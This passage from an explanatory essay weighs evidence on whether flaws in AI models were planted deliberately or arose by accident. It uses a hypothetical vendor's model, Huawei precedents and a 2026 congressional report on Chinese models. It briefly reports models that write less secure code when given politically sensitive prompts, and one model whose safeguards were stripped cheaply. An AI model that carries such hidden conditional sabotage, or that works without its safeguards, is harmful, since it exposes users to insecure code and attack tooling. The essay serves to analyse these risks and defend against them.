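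An article from New America, a Washington think tank, argued that intent does matter. If Huawei was giving Chinese intelligence a way in, or knowingly leaving flaws for it to use, the best response was probably a blanket ban until the company changed its behavior. If Huawei was just bad at writing software, other measures might be enough. The article calls a flaw a "bugdoor" if it began as an accident and the vendor then deliberately left it in place. The term usually means something else, but this definition describes a real possibility, since Tarn could be innocent of creating Heron's flaw and still have decided not to fix it.

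Stephanie's argument is right about a flaw the buyer already knows about. The charity has to repair a page that exposes its donors, whoever is to blame. But intent also affects how many *unknown* flaws the buyer should expect, and whether to trust the vendor's next update. Suppose an honest developer's model has a 5 percent chance of containing another serious flaw that affects the charity, and a sabotaged model has a 60 percent chance. The overall probability is

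P(another flaw) = 0.05 × P(not planted) + 0.60 × P(planted)

If the probability of planting is 1.5 percent, the result is about 6 percent, well below the 13 percent threshold for replacing Heron. If the probability of planting is 75 percent, the result is about 46 percent, and the charity should switch unless the alternative is nearly as bad. So evidence of intent can change a buyer's decision even when it is much too weak to support an accusation.

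New America also warned that calling ordinary flaws backdoors could make people less likely to believe a warning about a real backdoor. It said in 2019 that there was no public evidence that the known flaws were there to enable backdoors, and that telling a deliberate flaw from an ordinary one was nearly impossible without good human sources. Many countries were considering partial bans for this reason. That was sensible, since keeping a vendor out of the core of a network removes much of the risk at a fraction of the cost of a full ban.

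### The 2026 congressional report

*Beijing's AI Playbook*, Congress's November 20, 2026 report on Chinese AI models, uses Huawei as its main precedent. In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recall that a House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Carriers kept buying the companies' equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

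The fifth of the report's findings combines the warning about behavior that ordinary evaluations may miss with a claim that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence cited for this:

- Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics.
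- NIST and an American AI developer assessed that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its refusal rate fell from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent after someone spent an estimated $4,400 on removing its safeguards.

The foreword adds that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

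None of the report's five headline findings alleges that anyone planted harmful behavior. The foreword says that a company adopting a model also brings in the influence of the model's developers, including their priorities and assumptions. Every model carries such influence, whether through deliberate choices or side effects. The report has a classified annex and, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), draws on classified briefings, so the public can't assess all the evidence behind it.

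The public evidence supports some of the report's recommendations better than others. The coding studies are a reason to test Chinese models systematically, and the difficulty of tracing a model's ancestry is a reason to adopt the proposed provenance standard and "AI bill of materials". The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The hacking ability of Zhipu's model is a weak argument for these bans, because a criminal can download the model whether or not a federal agency uses it.

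A stronger argument is that restricting a product costs more as people come to depend on it. DoorDash told the committees that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately but might need six months to replace one that was part of a larger system. If waiting raises C₁ from $50,000 to $300,000 while C₂ stays at $2 million, the threshold rises from about 2 percent to 13 percent. An early restriction can therefore be worthwhile on evidence that would be too weak later. The same reasoning supports cheaper steps, such as keeping models easy to replace. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees acknowledged that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

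### False accusation and false clearance

A false accusation can do damage that a correction doesn't undo. Tarn could lose customers, and its employees could become suspects because their names are in the log. A state that believes another state has sabotaged its software may retaliate. The effects of an official accusation also tend to extend beyond its legal scope. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, points out that Hegseth claimed the order would stop the Pentagon from contracting with any company that did business with Anthropic, which goes beyond the plain terms of section 3252.

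A false accusation also stops people from looking for the real cause. If Heron's flaw came from a public dataset of badly built charity websites, other companies may have trained on the same data. Blaming Tarn would leave those companies' models in use and might persuade customers to switch to one of them.

Wrongly clearing a model leaves its users exposed and can make them less careful. The charity, for example, might reconnect its agent to the internet because a scan found nothing. But a clean scan may lower the odds of planting by only about a tenth, which is far too little to justify giving up a $2,000 precaution. Investigators should state what they tested and what they could have missed, rather than declare the model safe. Britain's Huawei board did this reasonably well by repeatedly describing its assurance as "limited".

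The charity can avoid much of both risks by acting in stages. On the first day, it could disconnect the agent and save the weights, prompts and outputs, then ask Tarn for an explanation. Before asking, the engineer should save any hashes and log extracts that are already public, because the request gives Tarn time to alter its records if it is guilty. The charity could then publish the measured behavior without claiming to know its origin. If the worry turns out to be groundless, reconnecting the agent will take an afternoon, but the charity won't be able to take back a front-page accusation.

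### Evidence from rivals and sellers

Most people who look hard for flaws in a model, including those at Cohere and Hirundo, stand to gain from finding them. This affects which results the public hears about.

Suppose a company that sells remedies would announce a gap like Heron's 90 percent of the time when the gap is real and 30 percent of the time when it is a fluke. Its announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of a real gap. If a laboratory with stricter tests and nothing to sell would also announce 90 percent of real gaps but only 3 percent of flukes, its announcement would have a ratio of 30. Both announcements are evidence that the behavior exists, but they provide little evidence about whether anybody planted it.

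The company's motives matter much less once others can repeat its work. Luria links to Hirundo's modified version of Qwen3-Coder, which anyone can download and compare with Alibaba's original. Check Point could test Cohere's account because Cohere had released its records. A seller that keeps its data private deserves more suspicion, especially if it reports only percentages.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. CrowdStrike and Cohere would have gotten more attention by alleging sabotage, but neither did. A denial from Tarn would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because guilty and innocent developers would both deny planting the flaw. If Tarn opened its training logs to an independent examiner, that would be better evidence of innocence, because a guilty company would be more reluctant to do it.

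Governments and their media have interests too. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the House inquiry largely political. The committees want American models to replace Chinese ones, and they consulted American AI developers who would benefit. But even if the inquiry is political, that has no bearing on whether a model's code is secure.

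Interested sources also cite one another, which can make it look as if there is more evidence than there is. Booz Allen modeled most of its prompts on CrowdStrike's, and the House report cites published code studies without adding new measurements. Multiplying a likelihood ratio for a study by another for a report that cites it counts the same evidence twice.
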